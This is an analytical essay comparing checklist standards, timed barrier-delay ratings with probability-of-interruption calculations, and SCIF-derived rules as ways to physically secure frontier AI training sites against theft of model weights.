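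The analysis recommends an overlay, a document that adapts an existing catalog to a particular setting by adding or tightening controls, and suggests starting from NIST's high-impact set. Thiergart and colleagues also wrote their draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, which they call "battle-tested". But they had to put their rules for constructing the building in a separate section, because those rules have "no direct NIST SP 800-53 equivalent". An overlay could still use the catalog's format. The catalog's sentence about physical barriers could have blanks for the attacker's tools and the number of minutes a barrier must hold, and an overlay for training sites could fill them in.

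### The case for checklists

Supporters of feature checklists have good reasons for leaving out delay times. The same checklist has to work for a bank's server room, a university data center and a cloud company's campus. According to TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, industry standards help operators manage complexity through structured, scalable processes. Requiring every wall to delay an intruder for at least ten minutes would be excessive for many of these sites and insufficient for a few, but almost all of them should keep track of who has a key.

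Checking a list is also quick. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a door has a card reader, that the reader works and that a former employee's card no longer opens the door. The check damages nothing, and a different auditor should get the same result next year. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company's own measurement methods should also produce "comparable and reproducible results", a statement that the 2022 edition moved from a note into the main text.

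This advantage applies best to simple facts, such as whether a camera exists. Assessors have to use judgment to decide whether the cameras are adequate. In a document on assessing a related set of requirements, NIST describes the procedures as flexible and says assessors can apply them with varying rigor.

A list also protects the security budget. TechRadar's *We're building the most critical infrastructure of our lifetimes*, an opinion piece, argues that without an assessment framework, developers of new AI sites could cut physical security to meet a budget or a deadline "with no compliance flag". Established operators have contracts that maintain the spending, but a developer rushing to finish its first site may not. An enforced list, even a crude one, could well do more good than a refined method that is optional.

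The strongest argument for feature checklists is that attackers can get in without forcing a door. A door that resists power tools for 15 minutes does not delay someone with a working pass. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out that in a data center shared by several companies, an attacker can "simply walk in" and plant a device or alter hardware. If ordinary losses come mostly from misused access, then removing old passes promptly, escorting visitors and reviewing logs regularly address the larger problem.

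A SOC 2 type 1 report covers only the design of the controls, but for a type 2 report the accountant tests whether they worked throughout a specified period. A laboratory's certificate for a door is no help if staff prop the door open every afternoon, but a type 2 audit might catch them doing so.

Risk assessment adapts the common list to each site. *Data Center Security Principles* (2026), from the trade association Security Industry Association, sets out this approach in twelve principles. Under "Risk-Based Controls", formal risk assessments guide spending, so that higher-risk places get stronger, layered protection and lower-risk places get less. "Defense in Depth" calls for overlapping layers, so that later ones compensate if an earlier one fails. "Early Security Engagement" involves security staff before the company buys land or signs a lease. Others, such as "Least Privilege" and "Zero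 Trust", limit each person's access and require continuous identity checks.

The principle of "Proportionate Security Friction" is the closest the document comes to an argument against heavy barriers. Under this principle, controls should impose only as much friction on users as the risk requires, and if two measures offer equal protection at equal cost, an operator should prefer the one that disrupts operations less. This makes sense for a site where hundreds of technicians pass through the doors every day. But friction here means inconvenience to authorized people, and a thicker wall delays intruders without inconveniencing staff, who use the doors. Comparing measures this way also requires knowing that they protect equally well, which for barriers would normally mean timing an attack on each.

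The twelve principles contain no figure for delay or response. The association calls them a foundation for more detailed guidance, so figures might follow.

### Two sites with the same audit result

Suppose that two sites store checkpoints of the same model. Both have card readers and cameras at the computer room, keep recordings for three months, log visitors, cancel old passes promptly and review their access logs every month. Both have intrusion alarms and a written procedure for responding to them. They differ in ways that these lists don't capture:

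| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest part of the room's boundary | Reinforced wall, 10 minutes | Plasterboard partition, 1 minute |
| First alarm | Vibration sensor, at the first blow | Motion sensor, once the intruder is inside |
| Work at the target | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Delay left after the alarm | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Response time | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Responders arrive | 9 minutes before the intruder finishes | 17 minutes after the intruder finishes |

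An experienced auditor might well object to the plasterboard. But none of the monitoring or access controls described above includes a numerical requirement that Site B would fail, and both sites could show the same logs, recordings and working card readers.

Even with Site A's wall and vibration sensor, Site B's responders would be seven minutes late. "Defense in Depth" doesn't solve this problem either, because Site B can count its fence, card reader and cameras as layers. Counting layers doesn't show how long each one would delay an intruder or whether it comes before or after the alarm.

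Supporters of checklists would blame Site B's risk assessment for missing this, not the framework. In their view, an operator that trains frontier models ought to consider an attack by an armed or well-equipped team, notice that help is 20 minutes away and add controls beyond the standard list, as ISO/IEC 27001 allows. If the company had followed the early-engagement principle, its security staff would have pointed out the response time before it bought the land, while it could still choose another site.

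This reply is convincing for most data centers. A company that hosts restaurant websites, for example, would gain little from a mandatory delay rating. It could reasonably accept Site B's figures, since a burglar would get some used servers and the company would restore the websites from backups.

The reply is weaker for a training site. To notice the problem, the risk assessor needs the same figures that a delay rating and a response-time analysis would supply. The frameworks require a risk assessment but don't require it to compare delay with response time, so an assessor who rates forced entry as unlikely may never do so. The assessment also starts from the company's own objectives. In SOC 2 these include its promises to customers, and a lab that owns its training site may have made customers many promises about their data but none about its model weights. Much of the harm from stolen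 weights could fall on people other than the company and its customers, so even a competent assessment might accept a risk that those people would not.

A government or an investor comparing the two sites would struggle to see any of this from outside, because an ISO certificate would look the same for both. The argument from scale is also somewhat weaker for frontier training sites. A common list saves money across thousands of ordinary data centers, but there are few frontier training sites, and each can cost tens of billions of dollars, so analyzing each one separately would add little to the total cost.

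## The case for timed delay ratings

Engineers who protect nuclear and military sites routinely calculate the probability of interruption, the chance that responders reach an intruder in time. The basic method is decades old and takes little computing power. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a version that ran on a programmable pocket calculator, and *Path Analysis* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2011), a course exercise, has students do the calculation in a spreadsheet. The case for timed ratings is that an assessor could make the same calculation for each site that trains frontier models, and that the result would be more informative about the site's security than a list of its features.

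### When the clock starts

*Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack on a protected site as a race between the intruder and the responders. The responders don't set out until somebody detects the intruder, so delay before detection gives them no extra time to arrive.

Each path therefore has a last place where an alarm is still useful. An engineer finds it by working outward from the target, adding up the time the intruder needs for each task until the total exceeds the response time. Rivera and colleagues call this the critical detection point, and add that the intruder's best plan may be to avoid notice until that point and then hurry.

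Barriers inside the critical detection point therefore add minutes of delay, while those outside it help mainly by making the intruder easier to notice. The Department of Defense's *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2026) predicts that any serious intruder will get past a fence in less than ten seconds. It says fences are still useful because crossing one takes an overt act that guards or sensors can detect.

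### The probability of interruption

Suppose a path has sensors numbered 1 to n in the order the intruder meets them. Let pᵢ be the chance that sensor i detects the intruder and the alarm reaches the responders. Let rᵢ be the chance that the delay remaining after that alarm exceeds the response time. Sensor i raises the first alarm only if every earlier sensor has missed the intruder. If the sensors work independently, the chance of that is the product of (1 − p) over the earlier sensors.

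The probability of interruption is the sum of these possibilities:

P = Σ pᵢ rᵢ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pᵢ₋₁)

For a path with three sensors, this becomes:

P = p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂r₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃r₃

This example uses an invented training site with sensors on the fence, the outer wall and the door of the data hall. The last column shows the effect of a stronger hall door that takes an intruder two minutes longer to get through.

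| Sensor | Chance of detection | Delay remaining | Delay remaining with a stronger hall door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Outer wall | 0.9 | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Data hall door | 0.95 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |

If the times are exact, each r is either 1 or 0. With the original door and a five-minute response, only an alarm at the fence gives the guards enough time to interrupt the attack, so the probability of interruption is 0.50. The other two sensors are much more reliable, but their alarms come too late.

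With the stronger door, an alarm at the outer wall leaves the guards six minutes to respond, which is also enough. The probability becomes 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95. If the guard company then moves its base and its response slows to seven minutes, the outer-wall alarm is too late again and the probability falls back to 0.50, although nothing in the building has changed.

All three cases would get the same score on a feature checklist, because each has a fence, three working sensors, a locked hall door and a guard contract.

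The formula also helps the operator decide how to spend money. In the original case, a perfect sensor on the hall door would not raise the probability. A fence sensor that detected 80 percent of intruders would raise it to 0.80. A response time of just under four minutes would raise it to 0.95, the same as the stronger door, so the operator could compare the price of a door with the price of a closer guard post. But two extra minutes of delay between the fence and the outer wall would leave it at 0.50, because guards would still have only four minutes to respond after an alarm at the wall.

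*Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978), written for the US nuclear regulator, describes an example that works in much the same way. A saboteur crosses a fence and open ground, then passes through two locked doors to reach a vital component. A camera outside detects the saboteur 30 percent of the time. A sensor past the outer door is 97 percent reliable but leaves the guards only 3.6 minutes on average to respond, and they take four. Alarms reach the guards 90 percent of the time.

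With Sasser's figures, the probability of interruption is about 0.35. One more minute of delay between the two doors would raise it to about 0.85. Stronger barriers could not raise it above 0.90, because one alarm in ten never reaches the guards.

Guards who interrupt an attack must also defeat the intruder, so Rivera and colleagues multiply the probability of interruption by the probability that the responders then win. If guards arrive in time in 95 percent of attacks but win only 60 percent of the confrontations, the site stops 57 percent of attacks. Only tests of the actual response force could support a figure like that 60 percent.

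### The weakest path

The calculation above covers one path, and an intruder can choose another. Suppose the invented site also has a roof hatch above the data hall, with a 90 percent reliable sensor and three minutes of delay after detection. If the response takes five minutes, the probability of interrupting an intruder who uses the hatch is zero. The data hall's rating should then be zero too, even if the path through the fence and doors scores 0.95. Averaging the two would be meaningless, because the intruder can use the hatch every time.

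For the same reason, the stronger door deserves its 0.95 only if every other way into the hall also holds for two more minutes.

Listing the paths by hand quickly becomes impractical. A building with four layers of security and five ways through each has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 paths. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have used software for this since the late twentieth century. The analyst draws a diagram of the layers and the ways through each one, including places where a shared wall lets an intruder skip a layer. The software takes a time and a detection probability for each option from a library, then searches for the paths with the lowest probability of interruption. Sandia's *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1* is a training version of this kind of software.

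The software can search only the paths in the diagram. If the analyst leaves out a cable duct, "the weakest path" on a certificate would mean the weakest path that anyone had thought of. This is a good reason to keep an ordinary checklist alongside the calculation, since an assessor who walks around the building and ticks off every hatch and duct could notice the missing one.

An assessor would also have to repeat the calculation for each target, from the checkpoints to the outdoor cooling units. The Defense Department's forced-entry guide already takes this approach, setting protection for particular assets inside a facility rather than for the facility as a whole.

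### When the times are uncertain

Real delays and response times vary. Guards may be at the far end of the site, and one team of intruders may work faster than another. Each r then lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the difference between the remaining delay and the response time follows a bell curve. The table gives the probability of interruption for the invented site when the standard deviation of that difference, a measure of its spread, is zero, one minute or two minutes.

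| Case | Exact times | Spread of 1 minute | Spread of 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original door, 5-minute response | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Stronger door, 5-minute response | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Stronger door, 7-minute response | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The site with the stronger door loses the most, because its success depends on an outer-wall alarm with only one minute to spare. With a spread of one minute, the responders to that alarm would be late about one time in six. An operator that knows less about its own times has to build more delay to compensate. At this site, two more minutes of delay at the hall door would return its probability of success to 0.95, even with the larger spread.

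The spread on a real path can be far larger. Rivera and colleagues analyzed test data for a path with seven barriers and 28 tasks, whose details they withheld for security reasons. The average times add up to 54 minutes. Their statistical model gives a similar median, 58 minutes, but a 95 percent range from 38 minutes to almost four hours. One barrier accounts for about 70 percent of the average total, so much of the uncertainty about the path comes from that barrier.

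Most of this range is on the long side, which favors the defender. An operator who wanted a single cautious figure for a certificate could use the 38 minutes and ignore the four hours. Part of the range's width comes from a shortage of tests rather than real differences between attackers, so more testing could narrow it.

### How a barrier earns its minutes

The tests behind EN 1627 and LPS 1175 follow the same basic procedure. A laboratory mounts a locked specimen, gives its testers a fixed set of tools and starts a clock. The product passes if the testers haven't made an opening large enough for a person by the end of the required time.

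The European test counts resistance time only while the tester is working on the product. Rests, tool changes and pauses to examine the damage count only toward the longer limit for the whole test. An RC3 door therefore has a resistance time of five minutes in a test that can last 20. The shorter figure is the right one for calculating delay, because a real intruder may not need the rests.

Each European class also assumes a type of burglar. BFH's *Testing services for burglary resistance*, from a Swiss university laboratory, describes the least capable as an opportunist who has little time, avoids noise and doesn't know how resistant the product is. That assumption is sensible for a house, but the people who would attack a training site might have studied the door for months. The experts who write such standards also don't all agree on the tests. The foreword to BSI's *Pedestrian doorsets,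 windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), which contains the test method, records that the UK committee voted against the new European standards, but BSI had to publish them as a member of the European standards body.

LPS 1175 is better suited to the calculation because it rates the attacker's tools and the delay time separately. Until January 2019, the tools and the time increased together in its ratings. Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* gives the example of a buyer who wanted five minutes of resistance and had to specify a product tested against tool kit C, even if a lighter kit was the realistic threat. Under Issue 8, the buyer chooses the tool kit and the time independently.

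The change also makes it easier to build delay in layers. According to International Security Expo's *LPS 1175 Issue 8*, two barriers rated F5 can provide ten minutes against an F-level attacker, so manufacturers don't have to develop a single product that lasts that long. Adding the ratings is reasonable if the intruder has to get through both barriers and faces the same resistance at each. The alarm also has to trigger before the intruder starts on the outer barrier, or only the inner barrier's five minutes count.

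### Delay in US military design

US military engineers have published delay times for buildings for decades. The Department of Defense's 1993 handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, had separate entries for delay time, the time to penetrate a barrier, and the times to get in and out. The department's *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2020) replaced the handbook. The 2026 guide has the same title and number as the 2020 document, which belonged to a series of enforceable criteria, but it is a supplement that binds a builder only if the contract includes it.

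The 2026 guide has four levels of protection that involve delay:

| Level of protection | Delay | Delay compared with response time | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | At least 1 minute | More than the shortest possible response | Sensors on openings such as doors and windows that open |
| Medium | At least 5 minutes | More than the shortest possible response | A complete ring of sensors |
| High | At least 15 minutes | More than the longest possible response | A complete ring, with two types of sensor |
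| Very high | At least 30 minutes | 25 percent more than the longest possible response | A complete ring, with two types of sensor |

The third column matters more than the second because the guide describes the minutes as general goals, which planners may have to adjust once they know the response time. At a site where help could take up to 20 minutes, 15 minutes of delay would not be enough for the high level, and the very high level would need at least 25 minutes under the response rule. At the lower two levels, responders would arrive in time only under favorable conditions. The levels therefore give a rough indication of the probability of interruption but do not quantify it.

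The guide's worksheet applies the weakest-path rule one layer at a time. The designer enters a time for each wall, roof, floor, door, window and utility opening in a layer, and the lowest time becomes the layer's rating. If a data hall had ten-minute walls, a five-minute door and a three-minute ceiling, the layer's rating would be three minutes. The designer then adds up the ratings for all the layers and compares the total with the required delay. If the aim is to prevent theft, the worksheet also has a space for the time needed to escape. At a training site, escape time would mainly be relevant to hardware theft.

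Finally, the designer works outward from the asset to find the layer where the accumulated delay first reaches the requirement, and puts the sensors there. This layer is the same as the critical detection point. If the total delay falls short, the guide usually recommends strengthening the inner layers, because they are smaller and cost less to rebuild. Delay close to the target also counts for more in the formula, because it comes after more of the alarms.

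Operators can adopt delay ratings and keep their feature lists. The guide allows designs that combine fixed requirements with risk-based ones, and notes that policy sets the response time for some assets, such as sensitive intelligence information. An AI site could likewise keep its rules about passes and logs and add a required delay.

However, the Department of Defense's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025) says that stopping intruders before they reach an asset may be very expensive, because it requires early detection, long delay and a fast response. For less valuable assets, it says designers will probably settle for stopping intruders after they have gained some access. That might be acceptable for a room of spare servers, but it may well be too late in a room where the intruder needs only to copy a file.

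### Better tools and better attackers

One valid objection to timed ratings is that tools improve. A door that lasted ten minutes in the laboratory may last five against tools sold a decade later. Rivera and colleagues noted in 2013 that the original experiments behind some of the military data were more than 30 years old. The 2026 guide tells designers to supplement its tables with newer test results.

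Standards bodies deal with the problem by revising their tests. LPCB's *Requirements for testing and classifying the intruder resistance of building components* (2020) lists Issues 6, 7 and 8 of LPS 1175, from 2007, 2014 and 2019, with smaller revisions in between. A rating that names the issue and the tool kit at least lets a reader see how old the test is. A checklist item such as "steel door" also goes out of date, but the list doesn't show it. Timed ratings for a training site would still need an expiry date, and replacing a wall after ten years is much harder than replacing a door.

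Another objection is that testers differ from real intruders. They work in a well-lit laboratory with no risk of arrest, and they may be more or less skilled. But several of these differences make the tests harsher than an attack. According to Sims in the magazine Security Matters, LPCB's engineers have the manufacturer's production drawings and installation instructions, and plan the attack around the product's weaknesses. International Security Expo says only 5 percent of products pass, which is consistent with demanding tests, though the figure comes without a breakdown and may include early prototypes.

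Rivera and colleagues also report that testers in some experiments got faster in later trials because they had learned from earlier ones, whereas an intruder usually gets one chance at the real barrier. An intruder might rehearse on a copy, but would have to guess how closely it matched. Rivera and colleagues expect noise, poor light, fatigue and time pressure to slow people down. Based on simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants, they suggest doubling task times to allow for severe stress. Those simulations are a weak basis for a rating, since a control-room crew in an emergency and a trained assault team may react very differently.

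The military guide adjusts more carefully. It adds time to the laboratory result for awkward tools and unskilled users, but it adds less as the assumed attacker becomes more capable, and nothing at the highest level. A rating for a frontier training site should probably also add nothing, because the attackers who matter most have the resources to train.

The objection is stronger against the choice of attacker than against the quality of the test. LPS 1175 uses at most two people, while the military guide assumes that up to six can work effectively on a single opening. A rating based on two attackers is weak evidence of how long a product would delay six. Testing with a larger team would fix this, and would cost more but not require a different method.

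### Figures that look too exact

A certificate stating a 0.87 probability of interruption would suggest more precision than anyone has. Rivera and colleagues say that budgets often limit testing to six or fewer repetitions, and many tests have only one to three. Expert opinion sometimes substitutes for missing data.

Analysts usually respond by assuming a fast intruder, a slow response and poor detection at every step. Over the path with 28 tasks, these assumptions describe an intruder who has exceptional luck 28 times in a row. One common shortcut halves the average times to represent an expert, which gives 27 minutes for that path, well below the 38 minutes at the bottom of the statistical range. Rivera and colleagues argue that such cautious assumptions make security too expensive for many sites.

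Choosing a cautious time for each task can also make ratings inconsistent. If one analyst treats a breach as a single task and another divides it into six, the second will get a shorter total for the same wall. Two honest auditors could therefore give the same building different ratings. A standard would have to specify how finely analysts divide the tasks and which part of the test data they use. This is tedious, but the minutes on two certificates would not be comparable without it.

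The chances of detection are even less certain. In the invented example, the fence sensor's 0.5 influences the result as much as any door does, and it is harder to test because it depends on how well the intruder avoids notice. *Electronic Security Systems* lists false and nuisance alarm rates alongside the probability of detection as measures of a detection system's performance. These rates matter because guards learn to ignore a fence sensor that goes off in every storm, so it may detect nearly everyone and still have a low p in the formula. The sensors may also fail together, since a single fault in the alarm panel could silence all three.

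For these reasons, Rivera and colleagues trust the older single-figure calculations to rank paths of similar length but advise "significant skepticism" about the probabilities themselves. A rating can still be useful despite this uncertainty. Site A in the earlier comparison had 13 minutes of delay after the alarm and a four-minute response, while Site B had three minutes of delay and a 20-minute response. If the delay at Site A were half the estimate, the guards would still arrive in time. If the delay at Site B were double the estimate, they would still be 14 minutes late. At a site with six minutes of delay and a five-minute response, however, the errors are larger than the one-minute margin. An assessor could report that site as too close to call, or withhold a pass until the operator adds delay or brings the guards closer.

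## The case for government secure-facility rules with a fixed alarm response time

Calculating the probability of interruption for every path takes skill, and the answer depends on uncertain figures for sensors and attackers. A simpler option is to set a fixed response time that every site must meet. The US government does this for SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), where agencies and their contractors keep the most sensitive intelligence. Someone must arrive at a SCIF in the United States within 5 or 15 minutes of an alarm. One group of security specialists wants sites that hold frontier models to follow the same rules.

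### RAND's five security levels

The proposal grew out of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND (2024) defined for protecting model weights. RAND, a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and matched each level to the attackers it should stop. An SL1 system can just about keep out amateurs. SL2 applies the industry's best practices throughout but does not cover insiders. Each level from SL3 upward keeps the measures of the levels below and adds more:

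| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main physical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Guards or locks at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders and routine sweeps for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | More guards and electronic monitoring; a log of all access; no devices near the machines that store weights |
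| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Still more guarding; supervision of everyone who enters; protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence |

RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It gives no times for these measures, so "more guards" could mean guards who arrive in three minutes or in 30. The only response time comes from the last item in the table, through the government's rules for top secret intelligence.

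The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart estimated in the 2025 conference talk *Security* that most frontier labs were then finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

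### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of its standard, from March 2026, focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

A site has Red Zones and Black Zones. Any machine with a network connection to the protected models must be in a Red Zone. Black Zones have no such connection but may be in the same building. Operators build Red Zones to the relevant parts of Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, the government's rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs).

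The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier, and pipes and ducts must not leave gaps in it. The zone has no windows unless a safety code requires them. Every entrance and exit has a vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect a second person slipping through. Only people with the highest of the task force's five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out, and dedicated power equipment prevents spies from learning anything from the power line. Wireless devices are prohibited.

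Sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the space inside. The response to an alarm must come within five minutes if the zone uses open storage and within 15 minutes if it uses closed storage.

Those two figures are the draft's main advantage over the commercial standards, whose public texts set no response time. Site B in the earlier comparison would fail under this draft because its response takes 20 minutes, and an inspector could confirm that with a test alarm and a stopwatch. But the draft doesn't specify how many minutes the walls must hold. A builder has to look that up in the ICD 705 documents, where the answer depends partly on the type of storage.

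### Open and closed storage

The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) defines closed and open storage. In closed storage, all the secret material goes into government-approved containers, usually safes, inside the SCIF. In open storage, staff may leave it out on desks and shelves.

The containers have delay ratings. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*, a Class 5 container resists forced entry for ten minutes, covert entry (which only an expert inspection would reveal) for 30 minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 hours. These ratings presumably explain why closed storage gets the longer response time. But a burglar who set off the alarm on entering could force open a Class 5 container five minutes before a 15-minute response arrived. Class 6 containers,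 the typical choice for documents, have no forced-entry rating.

A frontier training cluster fits open storage much better. A training run continues for weeks, so staff can't move the chips that hold the weights into a safe at the end of the day, and the cluster is in open storage at all hours.

Modified Class 5 containers are a small-scale exception. The DoD Lock Program's *Information Processing System (IPS) Containers* describes them as having their own racks, power supplies and cooling, and allowing servers to run unattended behind a closed door. One of these could hold the computer that stores a site's encryption keys. But putting a whole one-gigawatt cluster in containers is hardly practical, because at 100 kilowatts per rack it would have 10,000 racks, all of which have to exchange data constantly.

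Government rules already cover machines that are too large or too numerous for a safe. STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2026), which reproduces a Defense Department checklist, lets units leave classified equipment unattended in a vault, a secure room, an approved open storage area or a SCIF. A training hall could plausibly qualify as one of these, and the five-minute response would then apply.

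However, the draft leaves out an exception in the federal regulation behind the five minutes. Under the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, responders have 15 minutes to respond to an open storage area with "security in depth", and five minutes if the area lacks it. Security in depth means outer layers that make someone more likely to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the SCIF.

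Thiergart and colleagues require security in depth at every SL5 site. An operator who meets that requirement could therefore argue that the regulation allows 15 minutes. It is unclear whether the draft is meant to set a strict five-minute limit, and for a running cluster this is probably the most important point to settle in the next version.

It also takes little to qualify. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the detailed building rules under ICD 705, lists several acceptable layers, and a site needs only one. A fenced compound with a controlled gate is enough if the accrediting official (the government officer who approves the SCIF) accepts it. The guards could then have ten more minutes to arrive because of a fence that delays an intruder by only seconds.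 The extra time makes sense only if crossing the fence reliably sets off an alarm, and the item on fenced compounds doesn't mention sensors.

### The delay values in ICD 705

The specification suggests three wall designs. Wall A is three 16-millimeter layers of plasterboard on studs with sound insulation between them. Wall B adds steel mesh. Wall C adds plywood at least 13 millimeters thick, slightly thinner than the plywood that TIA's 2005 annex recommends around guards' monitoring rooms. Existing brick or concrete walls can also qualify.

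The table shows which wall goes with which response time. "Abroad" means SCIFs outside the United States that are not under an embassy's authority.

| Setting | Construction | Stated delay | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, closed storage | Wall A | None | 15 minutes |
| US, open storage with security in depth | Wall A | None | 15 minutes |
| US, open storage without security in depth | Wall B or C | None | 5 minutes |
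| Abroad, closed storage | Wall B or C | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Abroad, open storage, lower two risk categories | Wall B or C | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Abroad, open storage, highest risk category | Vault | None | 5 minutes |

The SCIF rules include a delay value, five minutes of forced-entry protection, but only for facilities abroad. Walls B and C are the same everywhere, so a US site that uses them should get similar protection. The figure is not a full delay rating because the specification omits the attackers' tools and number.

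The rules also link construction to response. In the US rows of the table, the weakest wall is paired with the slowest response, on the assumption that outer layers make up for both. Rules designed to stop an intruder in time would instead require stronger walls at sites with distant guards.

The allowed response time also depends on how secret the material is. STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026) covers rooms with equipment for the Defense Department's Secret-level network. If the site has security in depth, responders may take 30 minutes, or staff can inspect the room every four hours instead of relying on an alarm. The 30-minute limit is twice the one for Top Secret material, although a room doesn't become harder to break into when its contents are less secret. The limits reflect how serious the loss would be to the government. Someone would still have to calculate how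 long the room delays an intruder to know whether responders would arrive in time.

Vaults come closer to having a real delay rating. Their walls are steel plate, approved modular panels or reinforced concrete at least 20 centimeters thick. The DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* rates the doors at ten "man-minutes" of forced entry. A man-minute is one minute of work by one person, so two people working on the door at once might need only five minutes. Under GSA's *Modular Vault Systems*, the purchasing specification for the panels, the government keeps testing approved vaults to see whether their resistance to forced entry needs improving, which would partly answer the worry that ratings go out of date.

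### What five minutes would achieve

Whether a five-minute response is fast enough depends on when the alarm sounds. In a SCIF, the sensors are normally inside. The door switch has to trigger before the door has opened by more than its own thickness, and a motion detector has to detect someone within four steps. Both usually trigger after an intruder has already breached the barrier, so the barrier's delay doesn't give responders more time.

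At Site B, the intruder needed three minutes at the target. The next table applies the SCIF response times to that attack, first with a motion detector inside the room, and then with a wall that takes five minutes to breach and a vibration sensor that triggers at the first blow.

| | Delay left after the alarm | Five-minute response | 15-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detector inside | 3 minutes | 2 minutes late | 12 minutes late |
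| Five-minute wall with vibration sensor | 8 minutes | 3 minutes early | 7 minutes late |

Only the combination of the short response time, the stronger wall and an early alarm stops the intruder, out of the four considered. The SL5 draft guarantees only the short response time. Copying a large model may well take longer than three minutes, especially with the draft's limits on how fast data can leave the machines, but sabotage could take less.

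The intrusion alarm also has to be on. Staff arm a SCIF's alarm when the last person leaves, but a training site has technicians inside day and night. The specification allows some sensors to stay armed while others are off, so an operator could keep the sensors in empty halls armed. Technicians have to notice intruders themselves in the areas where they are working. Emergency exits stay alarmed at all times.

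A SCIF's responders may also be unable to stop anyone. The specification's section on alarm response doesn't set a minimum number of responders or require them to carry weapons. They secure the SCIF until someone with the right clearance arrives to inspect the inside, and that person can take up to an hour to get there unless the accrediting official sets a different limit. By contrast, the rules call for armed guards to respond within five minutes for an unattended aircraft at a US-controlled site with unencrypted secrets on board. A standard for training sites could copy that wording.

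This is partly because much of the SCIF system exists to make sure break-ins are noticed. eCFR's *Open storage areas* requires walls, floors and ceilings that show visible evidence of unauthorized penetration. An agency that finds a hole in the wall can assume its documents are compromised, change its codes and warn the people at risk. Noticing a break-in would help an AI lab in a similar way after tampering, but much less after a theft of weights.

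### Why start from the SCIF rules

Supporters can answer that a flawed rule with a response time is better than a standard without one. The SCIF directive, ICD 705, has also been in place since 2010, and private contractors already store classified material under the same federal rules, according to the eCFR. A lab that adopted them could therefore hire people who have built and run such facilities.

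The rules also require builders to secure the usual ways around a strong door. Floors and ceilings must meet the same standard as walls. Ducts with an opening larger than 620 square centimeters generally need steel bars or a grille, plus an access port for inspection.

The rules also set measurable targets for detection. Motion detectors must catch at least three of every four test walks, and staff repeat the tests twice a year. An alarm system may produce no more than one false alarm in 30 days for each area it covers. An automated entry system may wrongly admit no more than one unauthorized person in 10,000. An engineer could use some of these figures as a starting point for calculating a probability of interruption.

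Another advantage is outside scrutiny by the accrediting official, who reviews the design before construction starts, when moving a wall or a guard post is still cheap. According to the Intelligence Community's standard, shielding costs significantly more to add after a building is finished.

The SCIF rules on shielding would also do the most to fill a gap that the Foundation for American Innovation found in data center standards. Government specialists have worked on leaking signals for decades. A delay rating wouldn't help with these signals, because a spy with an antenna doesn't have to enter the building.

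In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued for reusing what the government already has, adapting it where possible and building new solutions where necessary. This is a sensible starting point, but it is harder to judge how much the rules need adapting.

### Objections

The draft removes part of the outside scrutiny by having the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the Red Zones, instead of a government official. Under ICD 705, the site security manager draws up the security plan for construction and the accrediting official approves it, but at an SL5 site the same person could do both. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It may not for the response time, because a company under pressure to start training would be judging whether its own guards respond fast enough.

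The specification allows a SCIF to fill an entire building, so size alone doesn't rule out a data hall. But some of the rules suit offices better than clusters. For example, power lines should enter a SCIF at a single point, whereas TIA-942 gives its upper ratings to sites with several distribution paths. A single entry point would leave fewer openings for an eavesdropper to exploit, but it would also let a saboteur cut all the lines in one place.

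The draft also calls for enough soundproofing to stop people outside from overhearing conversations. This matters in a meeting room but hardly at all in a data hall with thousands of cooling fans. ICD 705 waives soundproofing where nobody will discuss secrets, and the draft adopts only an applicable subset of the rules, so an operator could probably leave soundproofing out of the data halls. Thiergart and colleagues accept that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers.

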